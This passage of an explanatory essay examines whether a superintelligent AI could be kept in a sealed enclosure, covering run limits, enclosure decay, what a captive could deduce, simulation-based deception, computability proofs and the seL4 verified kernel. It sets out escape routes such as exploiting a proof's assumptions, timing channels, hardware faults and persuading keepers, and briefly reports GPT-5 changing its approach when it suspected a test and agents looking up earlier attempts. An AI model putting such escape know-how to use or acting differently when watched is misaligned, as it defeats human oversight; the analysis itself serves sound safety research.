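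The arithmetic of limited runs is sound, but the 1 in 10,000 figure is only an illustration, and Turchin does not think it would hold for a superintelligence. He guesses that confinement could suit a system about as capable as ten people working together, and that one equal to more than a thousand people would break through most of his defences. He thinks an oracle with an IQ of 1,000 would be unsafe to run even once. Limiting the number of ticks also does little unless the keepers limit how long each one lasts, because an hour-long run at a millionfold speed contains more than a century of thought. They might try to give the system goals that end with each run, so that it has less reason to plan past the end, though this would affect how they could use it.

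A limit also has to apply to everyone. If a hundred developers each ran such a system 1,000 times, with the same risk each time, the chance of no fatal errors would be about 1 in 22,000. Turchin himself expects any containment system to break eventually if millions of AIs run for many years.

### Decay

Switching the AI off stops its thinking, but the enclosure keeps ageing. *On Controllability of AI* warns about errors that enter a system after its design is complete, such as random changes caused by faulty hardware or a short circuit that alters a component. Even if the keepers proved their original design correct, the machine running ten years later may no longer match it.

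The organisation that guards the enclosure changes as well. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes two theories about how well people can run dangerous technology. According to normal accident theory, accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another. High reliability theory draws on organisations that have run such systems for long periods without a major accident because they train constantly and have a culture of watching for trouble.

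Shrivastava and colleagues, whose work Williams and Yampolskiy summarise, reconcile the two by considering time. They picture layers of safety as slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes move and change shape until they line up and something gets through. In this model an accident is inevitable, but they add that "inevitability is immaterial for practical purposes" if the accident would take far longer to happen than anyone means to run the system. The third enclosure in the table is an example of this.

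But the holes may also grow. A good safety record makes people complacent, and they gradually take shortcuts around the written procedure. Each shortcut seems harmless because nothing went wrong the last time. An enclosure with a constant annual risk of failure of 1 in 100,000 has only a 0.1% chance of failing within a century. If neglect doubles the annual risk at the end of every decade, that chance rises to nearly 10%.

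Keepers can counter decay by replacing parts, retraining staff and running drills. These remedies are risky because people have to go near the system and sometimes open part of the enclosure. Turchin notes that the Chernobyl disaster happened while the staff were simulating an accident.

Decay also affects the captive system. The forum post *Designing for perpetual control* points out that entropy prevents any learning machine from running forever, and takes "perpetual" to mean hundreds of years in practice. Without maintenance, a computer would probably stop long before that. Keepers who only want to store a system could therefore put it behind walls that will outlast its hardware, and leave the hardware alone. Replacing worn-out parts would give the system more time to escape.

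## How much could a sealed mind work out about the world outside?

To plan an escape, a captive AI would need to know about its enclosure and what lies beyond it. If it is fully sealed, it has only what it knew at the start, what it can observe inside, and what it can deduce from the two.

Thinking can be enough to make discoveries in mathematics. An AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős in May 2026, according to Zhang's *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*. The AI drew on ideas from the mathematical literature but needed no laboratory. At the other extreme, no amount of thinking will reveal a number that the keepers picked at random after sealing the enclosure. Most facts that would help an escape, such as how the hardware behaves or what the guards are like, fall between these extremes. People disagree about how many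 of them a powerful mind could work out with little or nothing to observe.

### The man in the cave

In November 2022, Effective Altruism Forum users titotal and Greg_Colbourn argued about how much an isolated mind could work out, in the comments on a talk by Deogin (2022), *Beyond Simple Existential Risk*. Colbourn had suggested that an AI could fit tens of thousands of years of thinking into a few hours. titotal answered that an immortal prehistoric human locked in a cave for fifty thousand years would still be unable to build a nuclear weapon on coming out, because technology requires experiments. Colbourn thought the same human could do it with access to the Internet. titotal replied that this would be no great achievement, since people have already invented the bomb.

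To make the disagreement more precise, titotal put four scenarios to Colbourn. Two concern a working blueprint for either an atomic bomb or a weapon that would kill everyone on Earth in the same second. The other two concern whether an AGI could plan the weapon that would kill everyone.

| Scenario | titotal | Colbourn |
|---|---|---|
| The man in the cave designs an atomic bomb after a million years of thought | No | Yes with the Internet, no without it |
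| The same man plans the weapon that kills everyone at once | No | Yes with the Internet, no without it |
| A boxed AGI plans that weapon from a snapshot of the Internet, which it can read but not interact with | No | Maybe, and in practice yes, because it would very likely escape |
| An AGI with full Internet access plans it within years or decades | Almost certainly no | Yes |

Colbourn first answered the cave questions assuming that the man was online. When titotal asked again, allowing the man only his memories of life as a hunter-gatherer, Colbourn wrote, "That would obviously be no for both." So they agreed that the man could not design a bomb without outside information. Colbourn considered this irrelevant to AI, which he expected to have Internet access from the start or get it soon.

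As titotal pointed out, the man in the cave could probably deduce quite a lot by studying the rocks and remembering the night sky. But he could not work out the periodic table, because most of the elements are out of reach of any instrument he could make there. A great many possible worlds contain a cave like his, so he might walk out with a brilliant design that calls for two elements that don't exist.

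Two forum members agreeing about a caveman proves little, but the reasoning seems sound. It applies to any mind that has to work out which of several possible worlds it is in without observing more of it. It is less reassuring about escape, which may take much less knowledge than building a bomb, just as a man in a cave can follow a draught to an opening without knowing any chemistry.

Colbourn also assumes part of what is in dispute about the boxed AGI. Colbourn's answer changes from "maybe" to "yes" on the assumption that the AGI would get out and find whatever it was missing, so it doesn't show that the AGI could work out those facts from inside. Colbourn expected people to let the system out, either because it persuaded them or because connecting it was profitable. The two went on to argue about whether an oracle could manipulate people through yes-or-no answers alone.

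### The falling apple

Yudkowsky expects much more from thought. The captive humans in *That Alien Message* receive one picture of the aliens' world every ten years, each about four million bits. They soon infer that the pictures show objects in five-dimensional space. By the third picture they have a good account of how those objects move, though they never learn all of the aliens' physics.

Yudkowsky infers from this that, in our own world, a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would think of general relativity by the third frame. General relativity is Einstein's theory that gravity is the curvature of space and time. Yudkowsky allows that Newton's older theory might still look more likely at that point. He adds that a single frame might be enough if it showed a bent blade of grass.

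He is answering people who say that there is a limit to what anyone can deduce from a finite amount of data. He agrees that there is one, but thinks it lies far above anything humans achieve:

- One more bit of data can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability.
- A repetitive message carries no more information than its compressed version.
- A bit carries no information about a quantity with which it has exactly zero correlation.

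Each well-chosen bit halves the remaining possibilities, so twenty bits are enough to pick out one possibility from a million. An uncompressed frame from a small webcam, 640 by 480 pixels, holds more than seven million bits. To show how high the limit on inference is, Yudkowsky points to Solomonoff induction, an idealised procedure that considers every hypothesis a computer could express, gives more weight to the simpler ones and updates them all on the data. It would need infinite computing power, so no real system can do it.

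In 2023 titotal, a computational physicist with a doctorate, published a detailed reply. titotal agreed that the first few frames would teach the AI a great deal. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, points near its centre shift more than points near its edge, and patches of skin disappear on one side while new ones appear on the other. From this the AI could guess that the apple is a solid, three-dimensional object. A third frame can reveal acceleration. After that, each frame adds less, and the two-thousandth adds almost nothing. Nor does it help to add data that carries little information, such as the pixels from a 400-megapixel camera in a dark room with its lens cap on.

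Newton's theory requires more than noticing that apples fall. It holds that all masses attract each other, including the apples. Two apples of 100 grams each, half a metre apart, attract each other with a force of

F = Gm²/r² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons

where G is the gravitational constant, m the mass of each apple and r the distance between them. In ten seconds, with no other forces acting, each apple would move just over a billionth of a metre. The reply gives a distance about ten times smaller, because of a slip in converting force to acceleration, but a webcam couldn't detect either movement. By titotal's estimate, a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, which is several billion times stronger.

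Averaging over a huge number of videos would remove random errors, but it might not let the AI find the attraction between the apples. If gusts of wind push the apples in random directions, their effect on the average shrinks with the square root of the number of videos, so a million videos reduce it a thousandfold. However, two apples side by side also change the flow of air around them, which may push them slightly together every time, and no amount of averaging would separate that push from gravity. Collecting data that isolates the attraction takes a deliberate experiment. When Henry Cavendish measured it between lead balls in 1798, he needed very heavy balls, a delicate balance and a housing to keep out draughts.

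The reply includes what look like photographs of an apple and some grass, but near the end titotal reveals that both are computer graphics. The software that made them contained neither Newton's theory nor Einstein's, so a mind that confidently deduced general relativity from them would have been wrong about where they came from.

The two writers are partly answering different questions. Yudkowsky says that general relativity would be among the hypotheses the AI considered. That is plausible for a mind that has already explored a lot of geometry, since the mathematician Bernhard Riemann worked out curved spaces before Einstein used them. But titotal attacks the stronger claim that the AI would rate the correct theories as likely. On that claim, titotal has the better argument. It also matters more for an escape, because an AI with the correct theory somewhere on a very long list would still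 have to choose which one to act on.

### Different theories, same evidence

Suppose that theory A holds that everything accelerates downwards at 9.8 metres per second squared. Theory B holds that all masses attract each other, and that an object about 10²⁵ times as heavy as the apple lies out of view below. After seeing some data D, Bayes' rule gives the odds between them:

P(A given D) / P(B given D) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(D given A) / P(D given B)]

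The last factor compares how well the two theories predicted the data. If they predicted it equally well, that factor is 1, and the odds don't change, however many frames the AI sees. Theory B does predict that gravity weakens with height, but only by about three parts in ten million per metre, which is too little for a webcam to detect.

The AI then has to rely on its starting odds. In Solomonoff induction, each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its initial weight, so a theory ten bits longer starts with about a thousandth of the weight. The AI would probably favour Theory A, which is shorter but false. titotal notes that the same frames would also fit a camera on a steadily accelerating spaceship. In Einstein's thought experiment about a lift, someone shut inside a small enough lift can't tell gravity from acceleration by any measurement made there. The evidence that favoured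 Einstein over Newton came from much larger distances. Mercury's orbit was turning about a hundredth of a degree per century more than Newton's theory predicted, and starlight passing close to the Sun bent by the amount Einstein had calculated.

However, Einstein had settled on his theory before anyone measured that starlight, which gives Yudkowsky's side some support. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that general relativity can't have come from finding patterns in data, because there was too little data. Einstein couldn't have deduced its axioms either, because deduction starts from axioms. He had to invent an explanation, which philosophers call abduction. Zahavy thinks large language models are structurally unable to do this. Even if that is true of language models, it may not be true of a superintelligence. The history also shows that one very able human could go a long way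 on little new evidence. But Einstein built on more than two centuries of physics, which a man in a cave would not have.

Researchers have begun to test machines in a similar position. The economist and computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and his colleagues gave a model data from many simulated solar systems that obeyed Newton's laws. The model did learn something, Zhang reports, but it came up with a different law of gravity for each system, all of them wrong. An independent researcher, Michael Hla, trained another model only on text from before 1900, then described experiments to it that had led to modern physics. It once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon, but it mostly failed. These results say little about a superintelligence. Hla's model had only 3.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns, and about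 22 billion tokens of text, according to AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?*

### Calculations that speed does not solve

A captive might know all the relevant laws and still be unable to work out what will happen. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, base this argument on chaos, meaning systems in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. Weather forecasts do worse than historical averages after about ten days. Better instruments help, but surprisingly little:

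useful forecast time = doubling time × log₂(largest tolerable error / initial error)

If errors double every day and the first measurement is a million times more precise than it needs to be, the forecast stays useful for about 20 days. Measuring a thousand times more precisely adds only ten more days, and no one can reduce the initial error to zero because of quantum physics. A sealed mind is worse off than a weather forecaster because it can't take new measurements of the world outside.

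Heninger and Johnson think some human behaviour may be chaotic too, which would make it harder for a superintelligence to control people precisely over long periods. One reader replied that people cope with the weather without predicting it, and that an expert pinball player keeps the ball away from the parts of the table where tiny errors matter. A captive superintelligence might likewise rely on its keepers wanting useful results, without having to predict any guard's mood on a given day.

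Other calculations are too large. An exact description of n quantum particles, each with two possible states, can take up to 2ⁿ numbers. For 300 particles that is about 10⁹⁰, and a grain of salt has far more than 300 atoms. In the thread below Deogin's talk, titotal points out that physicists therefore use approximations, which they have to check against experiments. Predicting the properties of a single defect in a crystal took days on a supercomputer in 2022, and the result was only roughly right.

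Earlier in the thread, Colbourn argued that leaps of insight let an intelligent mind solve problems with far too many possibilities to check one by one. This is sometimes true, and clever algorithms have often replaced brute force. But an insight about a real material may need testing on that material, which a captive can't do without a laboratory. A quantum computer would make some of these calculations practical, but the keepers decide whether to put one inside.

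### Simulated worlds

Keepers could also give the AI false information. One proposal is to train an AI in a small simulation, release it into a larger one, and repeat this several times. The AI might then never be sure it had reached the real world. If it saw a chance to seize power, it would hold back in case the chance was another test.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say they have heard this idea from senior people at AI companies, and they reject it in *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?* They argue that, besides having simple laws, the real world is big enough to contain a plausible explanation of how the AI came to exist and far more computing power than the AI uses. It also reacts in ways that would be hard to fake. If a superintelligence made a brilliant trade on the stock market, people might make a billion trades in response over the next day. The operators could easily invent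 a billion stupid trades, but not a billion that reflected human intelligence.

They add that AIs can already often tell when someone is testing them. The evaluation organisation METR found that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, sometimes reasoned about being in a test and changed its approach. They also don't think a superintelligence would be restrained just by suspecting it was in a simulation, because it would have no particular reason to think the simulators would reward it for being kind to humans.

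Most of this argument is about an AI that eventually reaches the real world and recognises it. A sealed AI never sees the real world or anything in it, such as a stock market. It could still notice that its own world was too small to have produced it, and infer that something lay outside. But that would tell it little about what was there, because very different machines can run the same simulation. People who suspect they are simulated, as in Yampolskiy's argument, know no more about the computer that would be running them. However, the designers may accidentally give away a good deal, for example by including signs in English, which would be a strong hint about who built the simulation.

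### Censoring the training data

A forum post, *A way to make solving alignment 10.000 times easier*, proposes a more thorough deception. The AI would learn everything in a "simbox", a virtual world with no information about the real one. The simbox would contain no computers, programming, mention of AI or any of our religious texts. Its setting might be medieval, perhaps with consistent rules for magic. Humans would take part only through text, because a microphone might pick up a conversation the AI was not supposed to hear.

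The simbox is meant to show what the AI would do if it thought nobody was judging it and so had no reason to fake good behaviour. Inside it, the AI could grow more powerful than the human-controlled characters who give it orders, and the keepers could see whether it still obeyed. If it killed the characters instead, the keepers could stop the simulation and try another design.

The post acknowledges that this could go wrong in several ways. There might not be enough text to make the AI intelligent, or a small slip might reveal that there is another world. The AI could behave well because it believed a god was watching, then lose that belief on release. It might also escape from the simulation, suffer in it, or want revenge when it learned the truth. To test for revenge, the post suggests letting the AI see characters treat other AIs horribly. That makes the ethical problem worse, and one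 reader objected that raising a thinking being this way leaves it no real chance of informed consent. The reader also thought that discovering the deception might turn it against people.

Leaving computers out of the simulated world may conceal less than it seems to. Much of the theory of computing is mathematics, which a superintelligence could probably rediscover by thought alone. Alan Turing described a universal computing machine in 1936, before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer. The post suggests pausing the simulation if its computing load suddenly rises, because the AI might have built a computer from materials in its world. It also says the AI will probably realise that it isn't human, if only because people take so long to reply. Censorship is more promising for facts that nobody could derive from mathematics, such as the laboratory's address or the model of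 lock on the door.

Even then, it is hard to leave everything out. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter language model trained on text dated before 1931. Zhang reports that the team found the model could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s correctly. It could do so because its training data included later text, not because it had deduced the 1950s from earlier events. Historical documents often carry the wrong date, and digitising them introduces errors and mixes material together.

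The British research agency ARIA (2026) found another kind of leak when it asked AI agents to work out the rules of hidden simulated worlds. In early runs, the agents could see old logs or shared folders, and they sometimes tried to look up earlier attempts instead of discovering the rules themselves. For people running an enclosure, leftover files may be a more immediate worry than an AI's ability to deduce a lot from very little evidence.

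### What today's models already know

The developers of the leading models do not censor their training data in this way. The data includes vast amounts of human writing, including physics textbooks, so a present-day model doesn't have to deduce general relativity from an apple. It very likely covers AI containment too. *A way to make solving alignment 10.000 times easier* objects to training on such data because it teaches an AI about people's weaknesses and their plans to shut it down if it fails their tests. Sealing the model afterwards doesn't remove that knowledge. If a superintelligence develops from models like these, it will resemble the AGI with a snapshot of the Internet much more than the man in the cave.

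A snapshot still leaves out everything that people never wrote down or published, and everything that happened after its date. If the keepers use a standard security product, the captive may have read the manual, but it would have to guess at any changes they had made. Suppose a plan depends on ten facts about the enclosure, and the captive has an independent 90% chance of guessing each one correctly. The chance of getting all ten right is 35%, and with twenty such facts it falls to 12%. A careful captive would look for a plan that needed fewer guesses, or one that still worked if some were wrong, but it might have no safe way to check its guesses.

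The snapshot also goes out of date. After thirty years in a fully sealed enclosure, a captive would know physics as well as ever and human nature almost as well. But the staff it had read about would have retired, and much of the software outside would be unfamiliar. More time to think would not update its knowledge of the staff and software, though a single delivery of new data might.

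## Does computability theory show that containment is impossible?

Keepers also face limits on what they can work out, including one proved in computability theory. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, use this limit to argue that total containment is impossible in principle. Their proof is sound, but it concerns judging what a program will do. It is much less clear that the proof applies to building a wall around the program.

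### The halting problem

It is easy to see that a program that counts to ten will halt and that one that keeps adding 1 will run forever. It is harder to tell for a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops at the first one that is not the sum of two prime numbers. It passes 4 (2 + 2), 6 (3 + 3) and 8 (3 + 5) and carries on. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number from 4 onwards is such a sum, so the program will halt only if the conjecture is false. The conjecture is still open, and there is no known counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, according to Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*.

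To solve the halting problem, someone would have to find a single procedure that takes any program and any input and always answers correctly whether the program will halt. No such procedure exists. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, give the usual proof:

1. Suppose there is such a procedure, and call it H.
2. Use H to write a new program, Q. Given the code of any program P, Q uses H to find out whether P would halt if it received its own code as input. If the answer is yes, Q goes into an endless loop. If the answer is no, Q halts at once.
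3. Now run Q on its own code. If Q halts, H must have answered no, which was wrong. If Q runs forever, H must have answered yes, which was also wrong.

So H cannot exist. Hamkins and Nenu point out that this proof does not appear in Alan Turing's 1936 paper, which usually gets credit for it, and that Turing designed his machines to run forever. Turing did prove that no procedure can always tell whether a program will ever print a given symbol, which is an equivalent problem. The logician Stephen Kleene gave the self-referential argument in 1952, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in 1958.

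### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues treat a superintelligence as a program R that receives the state of the world, D, as its input and can act on the world. They define a function Harm(R, D), which returns "true" if running R on D would harm humans and "false" if it would not. A second function, Control(R, D), blocks R if Harm returns "true" and lets it run otherwise. Control therefore works only if Harm always finishes and is always right. They prove that this is impossible:

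1. Suppose that Harm works for every program and every input.
2. Pick any program T and any input I.
3. Write a program called HaltHarm, which runs T on I in isolation and then, if T finishes, carries out an action that harms humans.
4. T can't harm anyone while it is isolated, so HaltHarm does harm if T halts on I, and otherwise does none.
5. Harm can therefore reveal whether T halts on I: just apply it to HaltHarm.
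6. This would solve the halting problem for every T and I, which is impossible. So Harm cannot exist.

If T is the Goldbach program, for example, Harm would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture before it could give a verdict on HaltHarm.

Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that "no single algorithm can find a solution" to every instance of containment. This is compatible with solving many instances, or even all the ones anyone cares about. For any one program and input, either a procedure that always returns "true" or one that always returns "false" gives the right answer, but it is hard to know which to use. They add that people deal with other incomputable problems by accepting approximate solutions, and that keepers would at best have an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". An earlier version, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), stated the same result without this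 qualification.

It is also harder to confirm that a program is harmless than to detect that it is harmful. Pérez-Acle imagines a gatekeeper who must stop programs from opening a safe. The gatekeeper can run each program in isolation and watch it, and will eventually catch every one that opens the safe. But a program that hasn't opened it after a thousand steps may do so on the next, and no method can verify every harmless program.

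### Arbitrary and particular programs

Yampolskiy believes that people cannot fully control advanced AI, but even he notes in *On Controllability of AI* that this proof holds only for arbitrary programs. This is also the main objection in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove particular ones, such as Pythagoras' theorem.

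Alfonseca and colleagues illustrated how hard containment would be with the busy beaver problem. One version of the problem asks how long a Turing machine, a simple idealised computer, can run before it halts if it has a given number of internal states. They mentioned about 40 five-state machines that people believed would run forever, though no one could prove it. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) have since settled the five-state case in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*. They determined whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts and verified the result with the proof checker Coq. The longest run that halts takes 47,176,870 steps.

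No algorithm can solve the halting problem for every machine, but people have determined whether each machine on this list halts. This was the first new busy beaver value in over 40 years, though, and a five-state machine is extremely simple compared with an AI. Alfonseca and colleagues cite a six-state machine that runs for more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps before halting. The theorem doesn't rule out a proof that a particular superintelligence is safe, but people might never find one.

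Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate the objection about particular programs. They assume that a superintelligence must be able to simulate any program, so guaranteeing its safety would mean solving the containment problem for every program. CSER replies that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, but people choose programs for a reason, and a superintelligence would presumably choose ones that helped with its work. This seems right, although CSER concedes that such an AI could still be very hard to predict in practice.

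Yampolskiy answers that people probably won't get to choose a carefully designed AI. He quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wrote that "we would be toast" if we had to control a highly intelligent machine that somebody simply handed to us. Yampolskiy expects a situation close to that. He notes that a leading machine-learning conference might draw 10,000 people and its safety workshop 100. Even if safety researchers are ten times as productive as the rest, he estimates only a 9% chance that the first AGI will come from people who designed it for safety from the start.

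Conference attendance is a poor guide to who will build AGI. Yampolskiy also uses "arbitrary" in a different sense from the theorem. An AI built by careless people is still one particular program, so the theorem does not rule out proving things about it. Such proofs would probably be infeasible anyway, because the program would be enormous and nobody would have written it with proofs in mind.

A particular program may also rewrite its own code. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) proves that no algorithm can always tell, from a version that is safe now, whether the next version will be safe. This is a problem for keepers who rely on a single inspection. But the proof assumes that the system can change itself in very general ways, and he accepts that it does not apply if the keepers permit only a small, fixed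 set of changes. That restriction would reduce the system's capacity for self-improvement. The keepers could also halt the system after every change and inspect the new version, though it would do no work in the meantime.

### Finite machines

The halting problem is unsolvable only for machines with unlimited memory. A real computer has finite memory, so it must eventually halt or repeat itself, and in principle someone could find out which by running it for long enough. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, point out that an ordinary neural network of fixed size always finishes its calculation. If its input has L bits, a tester could in principle try all 2ᴸ inputs and check every output. But there are more than 10²⁴⁰ possible inputs of 100 characters, at eight bits each, which is far too many to test.

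Pérez-Acle proves that no checker can always avoid all this work by reading the code. Suppose each program may run for a million steps, and a checker must decide beforehand whether the program will open the safe in that time. Someone can write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code, then opens the safe if the verdict is "harmless" and does nothing if the verdict is "harmful". A checker that finishes early enough for the program to act on the verdict will be wrong about this program. To be right about every program, a checker must sometimes run for roughly as long as the programs are allowed to run. For machines with m bits of memory, that can mean around 2ᵐ steps.

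Such programs seem to be rare unless somebody writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million short programs at random, and only 1.6% ever performed the forbidden operation. Running each program for 128 steps was enough to catch every one known to perform it. This is encouraging for checking ordinary software but less so for containment, because a hostile superintelligence might write exactly the programs that are hardest to check.

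### Judging a program or isolating it

No program can solve the halting problem, but a phone can shut down an app after ten seconds without determining whether the app would have stopped by itself. Similarly, an enclosure can block every attempt to reach the network without anyone predicting which attempts the system will make or what it would do if one succeeded.

Alfonseca and colleagues define containment more narrowly. They call a machine containable if some strategy prevents it from acting on the world when it would do harm and allows it to act otherwise. A fully sealed enclosure doesn't meet this definition because it also blocks harmless actions, but nobody building a prison for a superintelligence would consider that a failure.

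Their argument even relies on isolation. T can be any program, including a universal one, and it does no harm in step 4 because it has no access to the outside world. They also require Harm to simulate R without affecting anything outside. They introduce the problem by supposing that people have already contained a superintelligence perfectly, then asking whether experts could ever verify that it was safe to let out. This perfect containment is an idealisation and gives no evidence that a real enclosure would hold, but if one did hold, the theorem would be a reason to keep it shut.

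Other writers also draw conclusions about containment from the limits of prediction. Sawsan Haider argues that containment is impossible, but defines complete control as full predictability and total adherence to safety requirements. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, by Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), uses the work of Turing and Kurt Gödel to argue that sufficiently powerful AI will behave unpredictably. Both may be right that nobody can fully predict such a system, but an enclosure could still hold it, just as a sound roof keeps out rain that nobody could have predicted a month ahead.

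Keepers can also refuse to run anything they cannot prove safe. The eBPF verifier in the Linux operating system does this with small programs that extend the system's core, so it also rejects some harmless ones. In Pérez-Acle's terms, a gatekeeper does not need a verdict on every program, as long as there is a checkable list that includes every program the gatekeeper must run and excludes every forbidden one.

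The list will always leave out some safe programs. Someone can write a program that searches for a proof of its own safety under the gatekeeper's rules and opens the safe if it finds one. If the rules are sound, no such proof exists, so the program never opens the safe and is harmless, but the gatekeeper must still reject it. In a test on 483,641 programs of at most four instructions, Pérez-Acle's methods classified 98.2% as safe or unsafe, with no errors. They would surely do much worse on large programs.

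Refusing by default also addresses a worry that Iyad Rahwan, one of Alfonseca's co-authors, raises in the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*. He says that if a containment algorithm gives no answer, people won't know whether it is still analysing the threat or has stopped to contain the AI, which makes it unusable. Keepers could set a deadline and treat a missing answer as a refusal. But if they applied this rule to the superintelligence itself, they would probably never switch it on. They might do better to seek proofs about the enclosure, which is much smaller software.

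### Judging what comes out

Isolation stops helping once the keepers take something out of the enclosure. If they ask an oracle to write a program and then run that program on an ordinary computer, they need to know what it will do, which is what Harm was supposed to determine. Turchin's proposal to have an AGI write software that searches for drugs is an example.

They could require the oracle to supply a proof with each program. Programmers call this proof-carrying code, and a simple checker can verify the proof even if finding it took enormous intelligence. But a proof covers only the property that somebody wrote down. Opening a safe is a single, well-defined event, and Pérez-Acle warns that it is not a model of harm. A drug-search program could be proven never to touch the network and still recommend a poison.

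Checking whether a program gives away secrets is harder still. Suppose the keepers want a program to publish the same report whatever the value of some secret number. Pérez-Acle proves that no method can confirm every program that meets this condition, and that no method can confirm every program that breaks it. Two reports that have matched so far may differ on the next line. If one report stops growing before the other, the program may have stopped or may just be slow.

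Sentences and numbers are easier to check than programs in one respect, because they are finite and there is nothing to run. Melo and colleagues propose passing each output of an AI through a "judge", a function that approves or rejects it, and replacing rejected outputs with a default that the judge accepts. If the AI and the judge both always finish running, the judge will have approved every output that reaches the user. This works well for simple rules, such as requiring a probability to lie between 0 and 1, but Melo and colleagues say the main practical difficulty is defining the judge. To assess a new drug or an economic plan, the judge would have to predict what would happen when people acted on the AI's answer.

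A second AI could act as the judge, but Gumbau Mezquita argues that any supervisor capable of auditing a general AI must itself be a general AI, so each added supervisor would need checking too. This is less of a problem when the answer comes with a proof, since a proof checker can be quite simple. Most important questions have no such proof, and making the answers shorter does not help much. If keepers ask whether a reactor design is safe, the answer may be a single word, but they could need years of engineering work to check it.

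## Can people build an enclosure that cannot be broken from inside?

Proofs about an enclosure may be feasible even if proofs about the mind inside it are not. One argument for optimism compares software with locks. Someone can pick a mechanical lock because its parts have to move and moving parts always have a little slack, but software has no such slack. A program breaks out of a sandbox through a specific mistake, such as a check that a programmer forgot to write, and such mistakes aren't inevitable. The argument doesn't cover stolen passwords or gullible staff, which aren't flaws in the software.

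In practice, large programs always seem to contain mistakes. Optimists propose making the critical part small enough that people can prove it has none.

### A kernel with a proof

The best-known program of this kind is seL4, a kernel, which is the part of an operating system that fully controls the machine and decides which memory and devices each program may use. A flaw in the kernel can undo every restriction that depends on it. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, puts mainstream operating systems at tens of millions of lines of code. At the usual rate of one to three bugs per thousand lines, they contain thousands of bugs. seL4 has only 10,000 to 12,000 lines because it leaves file storage, networking and almost everything else to ordinary programs, which it keeps separate.

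To verify the kernel, its developers first wrote a specification, an exact description in formal logic of how the kernel should respond to every request. They then expressed the meaning of the code in the same logic and proved that the code never does anything the specification doesn't allow. A proof checker checked every step of the proof. Testing can't give the same assurance, because nobody could try every possible input.

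The developers finished this proof on 29 July 2009. It covered 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C code and ran to 200,000 lines, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel. The whole project took about 25 person-years, and Heiser attributes 11 of those to the proof. seL4's *Fact Sheet* now lists 1.3 million lines of proof, partly because the developers have extended it to more types of processor and more properties.

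Some later proofs matter more for containment than the original. On the processors they cover, a program running on seL4 cannot change data without permission, take another program's resources, or learn another program's information without permission. In August 2026, Proofcraft (2026), a company that works on the proofs, completed the last of these proofs for 64-bit Arm processors, the type in most phones. Another proof shows that the machine code does what the C code specifies, so the compiler does not have to be trusted.

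Nobody has found a violation of the seL4 kernel's proved properties since 2009, though the seL4 project has found small defects in every class of code that the proofs leave out. At the DEF CON hacking conference in 2021, the American defence research agency DARPA invited people to steal a drone running seL4, and nobody succeeded. This is only modest evidence, because the visitors were human and had a few days. The contrast between the verified and unverified code is more convincing, because the same people wrote both.

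### What the proof leaves out

A captive looking for a way out would concentrate on whatever the proof takes for granted. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists these assumptions:

- The hardware works as its makers describe, and nobody has tampered with it.
- About 340 lines of low-level Arm code are correct, including the parts that manage the processor's short-term memory.
- About 1,200 lines that start the kernel have left it in a proper initial state.
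- Devices that can write directly to memory either aren't there or behave themselves.
- For the proof about secrets, the model of the hardware includes every channel through which information can travel.

The developers know that the last assumption is false. The proof covers storage channels inside the kernel, but not timing channels, such as the one in Lampson's example of a program that varies its load on the machine. seL4 gives groups of programs processor time on a fixed timetable, which should close the crudest version of this channel. Until June 2026, the security proofs required a single timetable for the system's whole life. Proofcraft has since proved a version that lets a system switch between timetables, for example after startup.

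Hardware is a more basic problem. If a chip has a design fault, or if someone can physically make it misbehave, "all bets are off", as Heiser puts it. Some programs can cause hardware faults just by how they use the machine, so a captive might be able to make one of the proof's assumptions false. The proof also doesn't cover random errors caused by cosmic rays.

Recent work on the kernel shows why it matters which parts have a proof. seL4 (2026) reported in July that extending the proof to a new configuration exposed several defects in code that previously had no proof. A later audit covered unverified configurations and the unproved parts of verified ones. The AI company Anthropic reported a number of the problems, and seL4 released a new version with security fixes. These findings don't contradict the proofs, but keepers who had relied on the kernel's reputation without checking which parts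 had a proof could have left a hole in their enclosure.

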